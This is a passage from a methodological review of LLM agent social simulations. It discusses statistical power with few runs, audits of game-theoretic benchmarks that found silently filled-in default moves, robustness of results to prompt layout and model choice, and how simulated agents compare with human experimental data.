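This limit does not depend on the size of the effect. If a fishing group survived all three runs with chat and none of the three without it, the p-value would still be 0.10. With four runs per condition, it can fall below 0.05 only if the two sets of results do not overlap. A t-test can give a p-value below 0.10 with three runs per condition, but only by assuming how results are distributed across runs, and three runs are too few to check that assumption.

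Three runs can still be enough for an exploratory study, and a pattern that recurs across many models is stronger evidence than any one comparison. But surviving all three runs is weak evidence that a group survives reliably, because a group that survives only half the time will still survive three runs in a row one time in eight.

### SocCogEval and its missing comparison

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tests whether interaction changes copies of a model that start out the same. Its procedure, SocCogEval, puts eight copies of Qwen3-122B on a committee that has to divide a budget. In the Greenfield scenario, the committee awards $10 million in community grants, and in Riverton it spends $5 million on introducing AI at a manufacturing firm. The copies differ only in their private briefs. In Greenfield, half receive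 data that favour education, and half receive data that favour wellbeing and green space.

In the main condition, the agents talked in pairs for 30 rounds, but only with others in their own half of the committee. In the comparison condition, they received the same briefs but did not talk. Every agent filled in the BFI-10 before and after the run. This is a ten-question personality test, unrelated to budgets, that scores five traits from 1 to 5. The researchers defined an agent's drift as the total change across the five traits, ignoring direction, and averaged it over the eight agents to get one number per run.

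Drift was higher with conversation by 0.917 in Greenfield (p = 0.0008) and by 0.912 in Riverton (p = 0.0039), or about 0.18 points per trait. These p-values come from exact permutation tests on eight runs with conversation and five without. In Greenfield, every run with conversation had more drift than every run without it, and only one of the 1,287 ways to assign the conversation labels to the runs gives a difference that large.

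Over thirty rounds of conversation, each agent also writes a great deal about the budget, and this writing alone could change its later answers. A third condition tested this by having each agent write privately about the problem in every round, with no partner but the same number of model calls as in the conversations.

| Average drift on the personality test | Greenfield | Riverton |
|---|---|---|
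| Brief only | 0.762 | 0.713 |
| Brief and 30 rounds of writing alone | 1.450 | 1.425 |
| Brief and 30 rounds of conversation | 1.680 | 1.625 |

Solitary writing produced 75% of the extra drift in Greenfield and 78% in Riverton. Conversation produced more drift than solitary writing, by 0.230 in Greenfield and 0.200 in Riverton, but chance could easily explain these differences (p = 0.143 and 0.392). The 95% intervals run from about −0.03 to 0.48 and from −0.10 to 0.51, so talking to others may have added nothing or accounted for half of the total effect. The two conditions matched only in the number of calls. The researchers had not saved text lengths from the earlier conversation runs, so one condition may have involved more writing than the other.

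Zheng and colleagues conclude from their design that interaction caused the drift. This is correct if "interaction" means everything that happened during the 30 rounds, which is how they define the effect, but it does not show that the agents changed because of what other agents said to them. The better-supported conclusion is that working for a long time on a budget problem changed how this model answered an unrelated questionnaire, and that most of the change also occurred when agents worked alone.

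The paper's estimates don't support the further claim in its title, that interaction "breaks replicate independence". Interaction can change the average without making agents depend on each other, just as a fire alarm during a survey may shift every participant's answers while leaving them independent. Dependence would show up as a higher correlation within runs (ρ), but the estimates of ρ were no higher with conversation (−0.079 in Greenfield and 0.034 in Riverton) than without it (0.129 and 0.043). The largest correction for dependence, which counts 40 agents as 21 independent ones, comes from a condition in which the agents never talked.

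These estimates are very imprecise because they rest on only five to eight runs. They also treat all eight agents as one cluster, although the agents talked only within groups of four, so they could miss similarities within each group. The opinion study by Fadel and colleagues gives more direct evidence that interaction makes agents alike. SocCogEval assigned its conditions to whole runs, so researchers should analyse it by run whatever these estimates show.

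Counting agents instead of runs makes a large difference in one of the paper's smaller experiments, which removed the module that summarises conversations for the agents' memory. The experiment had two conditions, with three runs of eight agents in each. A test that treated the agents as independent gave p = 0.00000006 for Greenfield. The exact test on runs gave p = 0.10, the lowest value possible with three runs per condition, and the researchers rightly call the result exploratory.

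### An audit that overturned its own benchmark

A study with enough runs can still fail if its program records the agents' actions incorrectly. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found several such errors when they checked the first version of their benchmark against the raw transcripts. The benchmark covers 1,855 interactions among seven models in four games, plus an auction for comparison.

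The most damaging error came from a limit of 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text) per reply. Some reasoning models used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned an empty or unfinished answer. The program then filled in a default move without marking the answer as missing. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the default for an empty reply was to defect, and it replaced 78% of the moves of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The first version had described this model as timing its defections strategically. In the auction, the program filled in half the bidder's private value, which is the optimal bid in theory, so a model that failed to answer appeared to bid perfectly.

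The invented moves also distorted the results of models that had answered properly, because those models had played against the invented moves. The first version reported a correlation of −0.95 between skill at predicting a partner's confidence and skill in a bluffing game, which suggested that models good at one were bad at the other. After the researchers removed the invalid games, only four models had usable scores for both skills, and the correlation was −0.36. With four models, an exact permutation test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 2/24, or 0.083, so even a perfect correlation would not have been significant at the 0.05 level.

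A second error was in the theoretical target for the bluffing game, which the first version had calculated from payoffs the program never used. In the program's version of the game, each player receives a private number from 1 to 6, claims that number or a higher one, and decides which claims to challenge. The higher claim earns 3 points. Challenging a bluff transfers 4 points from the bluffer to the challenger, and challenging an honest claim transfers 2 points from the challenger to the honest player. The incorrect target was a bluffing rate of 34.0% for players with a number of 3 or less.

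Pechon-Elkins and Chun then solved the game the models had actually played. If a claim is a bluff with probability p, a challenge gains 4p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is zero when p = 1/3. In the equilibrium they found, players with a 1 or a 2 always bluff, all others are honest, and exactly a third of the claims at each level from 3 to 6 are bluffs. Players with a 3 or less therefore bluff two-thirds of the time, and players overall bluff one-third of the time. The old target of 0.340 was close to the overall rate, but the benchmark compared it with the rate for low numbers.

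The two errors together made a prediction appear confirmed. The program's fixed move in this game was to claim 1, whatever the player's number. This broke the rules for any higher number, but the benchmark still counted it as not bluffing. The fixed move replaced 99.5% of Kimi K2's moves and 86% of GPT-5-mini's, which pulled the recorded bluffing rate for low numbers down to 0.344 in the last two rounds. That was almost exactly the mistaken target, and the first version reported that the models had converged on the equilibrium. Among real answers, the rate in those rounds was 0.515, while the correct target was 0.667.

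A third error reversed a result about wording. The researchers had two models play the bluffing game under the original description and two rewritten ones. For the games with rewritten descriptions, the program did not save the history of play where the analysis looked for it, and the analysis recorded the missing data as a rate of 0. The first version therefore reported that bluffing fell to zero under both rewritten descriptions. The transcripts show that Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed about 59% of the time under the original description and almost as often under the other two. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 8% under the original description to 67% and 65% under the rewritten ones. These games contained no empty replies, so counting invalid answers would not have exposed the problem.

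### Preventing these errors

Programs should record an unreadable answer as missing and save the raw reply, and papers should report the share of valid answers for each model and condition. The problem also occurred in Bin Tareaf's naming game, where the program replaced unreadable replies with the first name on the list. Deleting invalid answers afterwards only partly solves the problem, because a model may run out of tokens mainly on difficult decisions, so the remaining answers can be unrepresentative. In a repeated game, the partner has also already reacted to the move the program filled in. Ideally, researchers should detect the problem in a pilot, raise the token limit and run the affected games again. If that is impossible, they can calculate the result twice, counting every missing move first as cooperation and then as defection. For Kimi K2's Prisoner's Dilemma, the two cooperation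 rates would be 78 percentage points apart, so the data cannot support a conclusion.

Researchers should calculate any theoretical prediction from the rules in the program and the information in the prompt, not from the description in a draft of the paper. The audited Prisoner's Dilemma lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt did not tell the models when it would end. The standard argument that rational players defect throughout requires them to know which round is last, so it did not apply. Scripted players are an easy way to test the whole program. If a script bluffs in exactly half of its turns, the final analysis should report 50% under every version of the prompt. This test would have revealed the false zeros before any language model played.

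A record of each run should include the exact model version, the date and the settings. In SocCogEval's additional tests, the DeepSeek-V3 runs with conversation used the model name "deepseek-chat", while those without conversation used "deepseek-v4-flash". Zheng and colleagues could not recover the exact versions, so a difference between the conditions might come from a difference between models rather than from conversation. Alternating the conditions during data collection, instead of finishing one first, also reduces the bias if a company updates a model without notice.

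A measure of change needs to be checked by asking the same questions twice with nothing in between. When Zheng and colleagues did this with GLM-4.7-Flash, the model's personality scores changed by a total of 4.85 points, compared with 5.67 for random answers and 0.55 for GPT-4.1-mini. The questionnaire could therefore have detected only a very large effect of conversation on GLM-4.7-Flash.

Researchers should choose the main outcome, the comparison and the number of runs before they see the results, and preferably register the plan publicly. With three unrelated outcomes and no real effect, the chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is about 14%. SocCogEval also measured conformity and consistency of wording, and conversation affected both in Riverton but neither in Greenfield. Zheng and colleagues did not register the personality test as their main outcome in advance, so readers cannot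 rule out that the results influenced the choice. They did fix the design of the solitary-writing condition before looking at its results.

A pilot can show how many runs the main comparison needs. Judging by the spread of SocCogEval's published run averages, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 between conversation and solitary writing would require about 25 runs per condition in Greenfield and more than 40 in Riverton; the study had eight and five, respectively. The plan should also specify how to handle runs that crash or have to be restarted. Zheng and colleagues used the last complete attempt at each planned run in their additional tests and kept completed runs even when the effect was reversed. Without such a rule, researchers can easily find technical reasons to repeat only the disappointing runs.

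## Testing whether the result survives changes of wording, model and rules

Thirty runs of one prompt can show how agents behave under that prompt, but not what would have happened if the researcher had written the persona as a list, chosen another model or let the agents see more posts. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) ran one world of fifty agents ten times from identical starting conditions. Most measures of the network and of individual agents stayed stable, so the result is repeatable. To test whether it is also robust, a researcher has to change parts of the set-up and check whether the conclusion holds.

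### Changing the wording or changing the system

A perturbation is a deliberate change to one part of a simulation. Ye and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A representation perturbation changes how the program presents the set-up to the model, for example by writing a persona as a bullet list instead of a paragraph. A design perturbation changes the simulated system itself, for example by giving agents a longer memory or different neighbours.

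Researchers learn a condition for cooperation if it collapses when agents can no longer punish each other. But if cooperation collapses because the prompt uses bullet points instead of sentences, the original result depended on formatting, which the researchers probably never meant to study.

Testing whether a result survives such changes also requires enough runs. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reframed its public-goods game as a "community project initiative", and a Llama model's average contribution barely changed, from 18.71 to 18.79 of 20 tokens, but the second figure comes from a single run.

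### One persona in three layouts

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, extended the experiments of their earlier position paper. They ran a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma 30 times per condition with each of four models: DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The persona was always a strategic player that maximises its long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit in its opponent's behaviour and adjusts its strategy to gain an advantage. They presented this persona as a paragraph, as four bullet points, or as a table with row labels such as "Goal" and "Strategy".

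Two GPT-5.2 agents playing each other cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph and 23.0% with the bullet points. Although the persona's aim was to maximise payoff, each agent scored 1.48 fewer points per round with the bullet points, a loss of about half of what steady cooperation earns.

| Change in cooperation, percentage points | GPT-5.2 | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
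| Persona: paragraph to bullets | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Persona: paragraph to table | −1.2 (ns) | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| Game description, largest difference | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 (ns) | 8.8 |
| Memory format, largest difference | 6.2 | 2.7 (ns) | 13.8 (ns) | 1.0 (ns) |

Differences marked "ns" were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The game descriptions used standard, moral or risk-related language for the same payoffs. The memory formats gave the history of play as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics.

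Results from one model were a poor guide to another. A researcher who compared the paragraph with the bullet points only on DeepSeek would have concluded that layout hardly matters. Gemini's largest shift from memory format was more than twice GPT-5.2's but too uncertain to distinguish from chance, so "ns" does not mean that a model is insensitive.

If a reply was still unreadable after one retry, the program counted it as defection, so invalid replies could account for part of a drop in cooperation. The simulation's logs mark these replies, so anyone building on the result can check for this.

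The published figures also imply a wording effect that the researchers did not set out to measure. In the framing experiment, moral language raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points. Cooperation cannot exceed 100%, so it was at most 80.7% under the standard description. In the persona experiment, cooperation was 98.2% with the same paragraph persona in a standard game. These baselines appear to be the same, but they differ by at least 17.5 points, almost as much as the framing effect. The paper includes two different descriptions of the standard game, and the one for the framing experiment adds an instruction to maximise total points, which may explain the difference.

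### From one agent to two

Researchers often test a model alone before putting it in a group. Ye and colleagues examined whether such tests predict what happens in a group by also having each model play four fixed programs: tit-for-tat, random choice, always cooperate and always defect. Their sensitivity measure, S, is the size of the change in cooperation, ignoring its direction:

- S_fixed is the average of the four absolute changes, one for each fixed opponent.
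- S_LLM is the absolute change when two LLM agents play each other.
- The interaction gap is A = S_LLM − S_fixed.

Interaction amplified the effect of changing from a paragraph to bullet points for GPT-5.2 (A = 0.752 − 0.271 = 0.481, 95% interval 0.327 to 0.622). It also amplified the effect for Claude (A = 0.462) and Gemini (A = 0.287), but reduced it for DeepSeek (A = 0.013 − 0.101 = −0.088). The researchers call the spread of a small change through interaction a "butterfly effect".

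The study did not test why the models differed, but feedback between agents is a plausible explanation. An opponent that always defects gives an agent little reason to cooperate in either layout, and a random opponent does not respond to what the agent does. When both agents respond to each other, a slightly greater readiness to defect can lead to retaliation and then to lasting mutual defection. Feedback can also remove a difference between layouts if both lead the pair to the same stable pattern. DeepSeek pairs behaved almost identically with the paragraph and the bullet points, which fits this explanation.

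However, sensitivity rose in three models and fell in one only for that pair of layouts. When the table replaced the paragraph, GPT-5.2's sensitivity fell from 0.589 against fixed opponents to 0.012 between two agents. Claude's fell from 0.429 to 0.143, Gemini's rose from 0.074 to 0.360, and DeepSeek's showed no detectable difference.

In the earlier experiments of Ye and colleagues, GPT-5.2 played against a program that always cooperated, and it earned 2.00 points more per round with the table persona than with the paragraph persona. Defecting against a cooperator earns 2 points more than cooperating, so the agent must have defected in essentially every round with the table and in none with the paragraph. Yet two agents with the table persona cooperated with each other 97% of the time, although the single-agent test would have suggested that they would exploit each other.

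A should not be read as a measure of feedback alone, because the prompts also differed. They described the opponent as following a fixed, unknown policy in the single-agent games and as another model with the same prompt framing in the two-agent games. An agent might cooperate more because it is told the other player is like itself. Comparing first rounds, before any feedback, would help separate the two explanations. Because the result is averaged over four opponents, a value of 0.271 could also combine a very large effect against one opponent with almost none against the others.

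Individual tests can also fail to predict group results for a mathematical reason. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes two players who each choose 0 or 1 at random and then choose again. The first player repeats its choice. The second sees that choice and either always copies it or always does the opposite. In both cases each player chooses 1 half the time, so the individual records look the same. But the players' second choices always match if the second player copies and never match if it does the opposite.

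No standard correction can turn single-agent results into group predictions, because some results would need adjusting upward and others downward. Single-agent tests are also an unreliable guide to which changes to test in groups. Gemini's sensitivity to bullet points was only 0.070 in the single-agent test, but the effect was five times as large between two agents.

### A network of a hundred agents

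In Ye and colleagues' second simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation posted, reposted and replied for 15 rounds. An echo chamber forms when agents interact mainly with others who hold the same opinion. Changing the persona from bullet points to a paragraph lowered the share of same-opinion interactions by 5.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 2.3 for Gemini, but raised it by 1.0 point for Claude and 7.2 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. All four changes were statistically significant, but they average to an increase of only 0.2 points, so anyone who saw only the average would conclude that the format had almost no effect.

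For GPT-5.2, the change in how the persona was written affected whom agents addressed much more than what they did. In paired runs, agents chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time but the same target only 55.1% of the time. The second figure is hard to interpret alone, because targets would also differ between two runs with identical prompts. The average share of interactions with agents of a different opinion is better evidence, and it rose by 5.15 points. The two versions also differed in more than layout, since the bullet version gave the agent's opinion as a number from −2 to 2 with a key, while the paragraph put it into words.

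Changing the simulation's design also changed the results. In the position paper, Ye and colleagues varied how strongly the initial network connected like-minded agents. The share of same-opinion interactions was 46.2% in the least clustered network and about 54% in the other two. Using 50% as the threshold, they concluded that the echo chamber appeared only in the more clustered networks. But the simulation had three groups (against regulation, neutral and in favour), and a 50% threshold suits two equal groups. Even in the least clustered network, agents interacted with their own group more than chance would predict. The later paper calls the evidence on whether an echo chamber formed inconclusive, because the researchers had not specified what would count as one.

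The two papers' results also differ on which other design choices matter for GPT-5.2. In May, showing agents ten posts instead of five strengthened the echo chamber, while raising the probability that an agent was active from 0.3 to 0.5 had no significant effect. In October, raising that probability strengthened the echo chamber, while showing more posts had no significant effect. Both papers measured stance assortativity, which is 0 when agents choose partners regardless of opinion and 1 when they interact only with their own side. The larger feed raised it by 0.030 in May and 0.001 in October. Chance could explain that difference, especially as the May tests were not corrected for the number of comparisons. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the difference in activity, which had an effect of 0.068 in October, with an interval from 0.041 to 0.095, so an audit can need replication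 as much as the result it tests.

### The taxonomy and the audit card

Ye and colleagues developed TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits in LLM Simulations), which groups the possible changes to a simulation to help researchers decide what to vary.

| Kind of change | What a researcher can vary |
|---|---|
| Representation | Layout; order and placement of instructions; wording; form of the history; order in which interactions are presented |
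| Design: the agent | Model and settings; content of the persona; beliefs and reasoning; memory |
| Design: interaction | Who acts when, what they see and what they can do; interventions |
| Design: the whole system | Network and platform rules; size and make-up of the population |

An accompanying audit card sets out the procedure. Researchers first state the claim and what must survive, such as the direction of an effect. Before seeing results, they classify each planned change and register the alternatives, models, number of runs and criterion for success. They then report the size and uncertainty of every effect and give one of four verdicts. A claim is robust if it survives every change, with adequate coverage and precision. It is scope-limited if it holds only under some socially meaningful conditions, and implementation-sensitive if it depends on choices that should not matter. Otherwise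 the verdict is inconclusive. The claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably is implementation-sensitive, because using a bullet list overturned it.

The verdict depends on a judgement about which changes are "context-relevant", meaning that they correspond to something meaningful in the situation being modelled. Ye and colleagues treat the number of posts in a feed as irrelevant to echo chambers, although they also describe exposure to posts as central to models of them. Real platforms differ in what they show users, so one could equally count feed size as relevant. If feed size then affected the result, that would limit the claim's scope instead of counting against it. Researchers should therefore record their reasons for each classification before they know which one would favour their claim.

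### Spending a fixed number of runs

No study can test every change, so Ye and colleagues recommend choosing changes relevant to the claimed mechanism, covering a meaningful range of alternatives, and testing several model families before making a claim about LLM agents in general.

Testing two wordings is rarely enough to show how much a result depends on wording. Zheng and colleagues simulated 30 classic social experiments and scored each model by how often it reproduced the direction of the human result, minus how often it reversed that direction. Under the original wording, GLM-5.3 scored highest of the eight models, at 0.453, and the lowest score was 0.140. GLM-5.3's score ranged from 0.220 to 0.593 across five paraphrases of the instruction that assigned agents their role, which is a wider gap than the one between the best and worst models. The choice of paraphrase could therefore matter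 more than the choice of model, and a researcher who kept only the best paraphrase would overstate how well the simulation works.

Suppose a team can do at most 240 runs to test the claim that messages increase cooperation between LLM agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The difference in cooperation between games with and without messages has to hold when the wording, model or rules change, so every set-up needs both kinds of game.

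| Stage | Set-ups | Runs per set-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 3 models × 4 prompts (original, bullet persona, table persona, reworded game) | 4 with messages, 4 without | 96 |
| Confirmation | The original and the 2 set-ups where messages helped least | 24 with messages, 24 without | 144 |

The published interval for GPT-5.2's 75-point shift implies that cooperation varies between runs with a standard deviation of roughly 25 points. If the same holds here, screening measures the effect of messages in each set-up only to within about 43 points either way, which is enough to detect a dramatic reversal but little else. Confirmation narrows this margin to about 15 points. Confirmation should use only new runs, because the set-ups that looked weakest in screening will have done so partly by chance.

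Using all 240 runs on the original prompt would narrow the margin to about 6 points, but the result would cover only one prompt and one model. If the claim survives the two-stage plan, the team can report that it held for three models and four prompts, and should add that it did not vary the payoffs, the number of rounds or the memory format. To support a claim about why messages help, the team would also need to change the design.

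### People respond to wording too

Some researchers may object that this standard is unfair because framing also changes human behaviour. *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game* cites an experiment in which American students were more than twice as likely to cooperate when a game was called a "community game" rather than a "Wall Street game". *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) reviews many similar results and attributes much of the effect to wording that activates moral concerns.

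Sensitivity to wording does not by itself make an agent unlike a person, but human framing effects have limits that researchers can look for in models. *Investigating Dishonesty* notes that the effect of a game's name disappears when players move one after the other, which suggests that the name mainly changes what people expect others to do. If a model still responds to the name after seeing its partner's move, its sensitivity probably works differently. In *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Mieth, Buchner and Bell, 2021), the options were labelled "I cooperate" and "I cheat" for some participants and "A" and "B" for others. The moral labels increased cooperation only when partners punished defection. GPT-5.2 cooperated more under moral language without any punishment, but that experiment reworded the whole description, not just the labels.

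A stronger objection is that the layout may change the prompt's meaning. The bullet points and the table used the same four phrases, but the table labelled one "Goal" and another "Strategy". A reader could take the table as one aim with advice on how to reach it, and the bullet points as four equally important commands, including one to gain an advantage. That might explain why GPT-5.2 cooperated when given the table but not the bullet points. It would not explain why Gemini responded to both in the same way. Adding the labels to the bullet points would test this explanation. If GPT-5.2 then cooperated, the problem would be an ambiguous persona, which the researcher could fix by stating which aim comes first.

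### When sensitivity is a finding

Whether a change in the result is a finding or an artefact depends on whether the target contains the thing that changed.

| What changes the result | Claim about people | Claim about deployed AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of the persona | Artefact, unless the layout changes the meaning | Finding, if operators use both layouts |
| Name or description of the game | Finding, if people respond similarly | Finding, if real instructions vary in this way |
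| Model family | Artefact | Finding about the models compared |
| Punishment or network structure | Finding about when the claim holds | Finding, if deployed systems differ in this way |
| Unreadable replies counted as defection | Artefact | Artefact, unless the deployed system does the same |

For deployed agents, the prompt and the interface are part of the system. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) had seven models choose how much to take from a shared resource, and compared their choices when a value was already filled in with their choices when the field was empty. On average, the models chose each of the six values tested more often when it was pre-filled, even one that no sensible strategy recommends. Telling the model to "select whatever number you prefer" weakened the effect, and the same model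 could follow the pre-filled value under one wording and almost ignore it under another.

The effect would matter to a company whose purchasing agent fills in other companies' forms, even though it depends on wording. The experiment covered single decisions, with step-by-step reasoning switched off in the GPT models, so agents that reason first may respond differently. A researcher who tests one wording and describes the result as a trait of the model is reporting an artefact of that wording. It would be better to collect prompts that operators really use and report how behaviour varies across them, including the worst case, because an operator might reformat a prompt without expecting the agents to behave differently.

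## Comparing simulated agents with human data

A result can hold across changes of wording, model and rules and still be wrong about people. If a study makes a claim about people, its agents also have to behave like people in the respects that matter to that claim. Researchers can check this at several levels, but agreement at one level is weak evidence of agreement at the others.

### Three levels of comparison

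The simplest comparison uses the group's average over time, such as the share of players who cooperate in each round. A more detailed one uses the spread between individuals, since some people cooperate almost always and others almost never. The most demanding one uses how individuals respond to others, such as how likely a player is to cooperate after seeing most of its neighbours defect.

An average cannot reveal the rule behind it. Suppose every player cooperates with probability a after cooperating in the previous round and with probability b after defecting. The share of cooperators, x, settles where x = xa + (1 − x)b, which gives

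x = b / (1 − a + b)

Two groups of players could each have a long-run cooperation rate of 30%. In the first, players have a 30% chance of cooperating whatever their last move was. In the second, they have a 65% chance of cooperating if they cooperated last time and a 15% chance if they didn't. A campaign that made cooperators 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate again would raise the rate to about 33% in the first group and 37.5% in the second.

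### How published studies validate their agents

Most researchers have used weaker evidence than any of these comparisons. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 simulations of human social behaviour found through a search in March 2025. Subjective assessment was the main form of validation in 22 of them and the only form in 15.

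In 12 studies, a main method was to have experts, paid online workers or another language model judge whether the agents' behaviour was believable. In 14, researchers argued that the outcome resembled a well-known pattern, such as conformity or the formation of echo chambers, without measuring how closely. Twelve relied mainly on human data, such as social media records or experimental results. These counts overlap because some studies had more than one main method. One person coded all the studies, so another coder might have classified borderline cases differently.

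Plausibility ratings are weak evidence that simulated agents resemble people, because untrained raters struggle to tell AI-generated text from human text and may miss large differences. Statistical comparisons show that language models write longer, politer and more articulate messages than people do. Using a language model as the rater adds another problem, since models tend to rate their own output higher than other text.

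Ratings also tend to measure the wrong thing. Larooij and Törnberg give the example of a simulation meant to show how a platform's algorithm affects its users. Believable posts do not help validate such a simulation, because its claim depends on what users share and whom they follow. They say validation should at least address the outcome or mechanism in the claim, use human data and cover several runs. Most of the studies they reviewed had only one run.

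Even studies that use human data often check only the average. In the review by Wu and colleagues, all 14 studies with a human benchmark checked averages, but only nine checked the spread. Nine of the 21 studies reviewed asked questions whose answers depend heavily on differences between individuals, such as when a population reaches a tipping point, and only four of those checked both the average and the spread. GovSim, the fishing simulation, was among the seven studies with no human benchmark.

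### A networked dilemma tested at all three levels

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* made all three comparisons. Its benchmark was a large experiment by Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, in which people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on two networks. One was a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each on average, and the other was a heterogeneous network of 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. In every round, each player chose one action to use with all neighbours.

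From each neighbour, players earned 7 for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 otherwise. A player facing a defector therefore earned nothing whether they cooperated or defected, so the dilemma was slightly weaker than the standard one. Theorists had suggested that the heterogeneous network would promote cooperation, but people cooperated at similar levels on both networks. In a control condition, the experimenters reshuffled everyone's neighbours after each round.

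For the simulation, the researchers placed an LLM agent at every position and gave it instructions modelled on the human ones. They called the two actions GREEN and BROWN to make the game harder to recognise, and told each agent that its neighbours were human. They first tried nine open-weight models on the lattice. Cooperation levels differed widely, and they kept the model closest to the human average, a version of Meta's Llama 4 from 2025.

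The group-level results matched the human data fairly well. Cooperation fell in the early rounds and then stabilised, as it had among people, and the two networks again produced similar levels. The spread between individuals, shown in the table as the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates, matched less well.

| | People: average (spread) | Agents: average (spread) | Agents' variance as a share of human variance |
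|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 0.368 (0.170) | 0.291 (0.069) | 16% |
| Lattice, reshuffled | 0.292 (0.209) | 0.238 (0.047) | 5% |
| Heterogeneous | 0.405 (0.158) | 0.314 (0.148) | 88% |
| Heterogeneous, reshuffled | 0.322 (0.209) | 0.361 (0.089) | 18% |

Even identical players would differ a little by chance. If every player had a 29.1% chance of cooperating in each round, their cooperation rates over 50 rounds would have a standard deviation of about 0.064. If the game lasted about that long, the agents on the lattice hardly differed from one another.

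Reshuffling suggests that the heterogeneous network is only an apparent exception. When nobody kept the same neighbours, people varied more and agents varied less. So the variety among people seems to come largely from the people themselves, while the variety among agents seems to come from their positions in the network.

To compare decision rules, the researchers calculated how often players cooperated depending on what share of their neighbours had cooperated in the previous round. They did this separately for players who had just cooperated and players who had just defected. On the lattice, the root-mean-square difference between the agents' and humans' cooperation rates was 0.397 after cooperation, or about 40 percentage points. The difference was smaller after defection, at 0.237, but the agents responded to having more cooperative neighbours in the opposite direction from humans. These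 curves changed little over 20 repeated runs.

The study also ranked people and agents from least to most cooperative and averaged the gap in cooperation between those at the same rank. On the heterogeneous network, this average gap was 0.091 for the language-model agents and 0.074 for hypothetical players who chose at random, all with the same probability of cooperating. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language model because that probability was set to the human average. The agents' average cooperation was also 0.091 below the human average, so their low overall cooperation is enough to account for the gap.

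### Selecting a model and adding random agents

The researchers chose Llama 4 because it fitted the lattice data, so its agreement with those data is not an independent test. When nine models produce very different levels of cooperation, one is likely to be close to the human level by chance. The other three conditions are a better test, and the typical error in the cooperation curve was similar there (0.079 to 0.107, compared with 0.098 on the lattice). But the human averages differ so little between conditions that a model near the right level in one will be fairly close in all. Choosing the model using one human experiment and testing it on another would be much more convincing.

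Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues suspected that some of their participants played without a stable strategy, so the researchers running the simulation replaced 20% of the agents with programs that cooperated or defected with equal probability. On the lattice, the correlation between the human and simulated cooperation curves rose from 0.612 to 0.690, and the correlation between their round-to-round changes rose from 0.276 to 0.469. The error in the decision rule after cooperation fell from 0.397 to 0.255. But the slope after defection remained inverted, and the error in the cooperation curve rose slightly, to 0.109.

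Random agents also widen the spread without making the language-model agents differ more from one another. If 20% of players are random agents that cooperate about half the time and the rest behave as before, the spread rises from 0.069 to about 0.11. This produces two groups of similar agents rather than a varied population.

The researchers also tried other proportions of random agents. The cooperation curve fitted best with 60%, which halved the error to 0.049. Random agents cooperate half the time, so adding them raises an average that was too low, even if few participants chose at random. A better fit to the average is therefore poor grounds for accepting a model of individuals. The paper presents the 20% mixture as an illustration, not a correction.

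### Why agents are too alike

Wu and colleagues trace the lack of variety to training. A language model learns to predict likely text, which favours common responses over rare ones. Later training on users' preferences can narrow its behaviour further. In a game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, GPT-4 reproduced the most popular human choices (33, 50 and 66) but rarely chose the numbers in between.

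Simple personas do not reliably solve this. In the networked study, telling agents that they were high-school students, or giving them a gender, made no meaningful difference. Varying the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, did not help either. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that demographic labels can lead a model to produce stereotypes. Simulated groups may then differ from each other while the members of each group remain nearly identical. The researchers recommend giving the model much richer material, such as a long interview with the person it simulates.

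### Matching the start but not the rest

Bin Tareaf used equivalence tests to decide whether agents matched people, because a small or noisy study can easily miss a real difference. The researcher sets in advance the largest difference that still counts as a match, and a model passes only if the entire 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

In the public-goods game, each of four players could contribute up to 20 points in each of ten rounds. People typically contribute about 50% at first and 15% by the end. Eight of eleven small open models came within 10 percentage points of the human figure for the first round, but none came that close in the last round. Seven models contributed more at the end than at the start, three did not change, and one fell from 15% to zero.

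The first-round matches are less impressive than they sound, since half is an obvious amount to give. Qwen3-14B contributed exactly half in the first and last rounds of every run. Contributions fell from 48% to 7% for a rule-based player that gives more when others do, which is much closer to the human pattern. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, none of the twelve models tested cooperated at a rate within the human range of 20% to 50%, but a simple trial-and-error learner cooperated 42% of the time.

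In the human experiment used as the benchmark, contributions rose when players could pay to punish each other. In four of the nine models, final contributions fell instead, by as much as 53 percentage points, and the models that spent most on punishing tended to have the largest falls. The Qwen3 models ran with their reasoning mode off, and larger reasoning models might do better.

### From replication to new predictions

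Reproducing a human result is mainly useful as preparation for predicting one that nobody has measured. Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) tried to go from reproduction to prediction with GPT-4o agents in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*.

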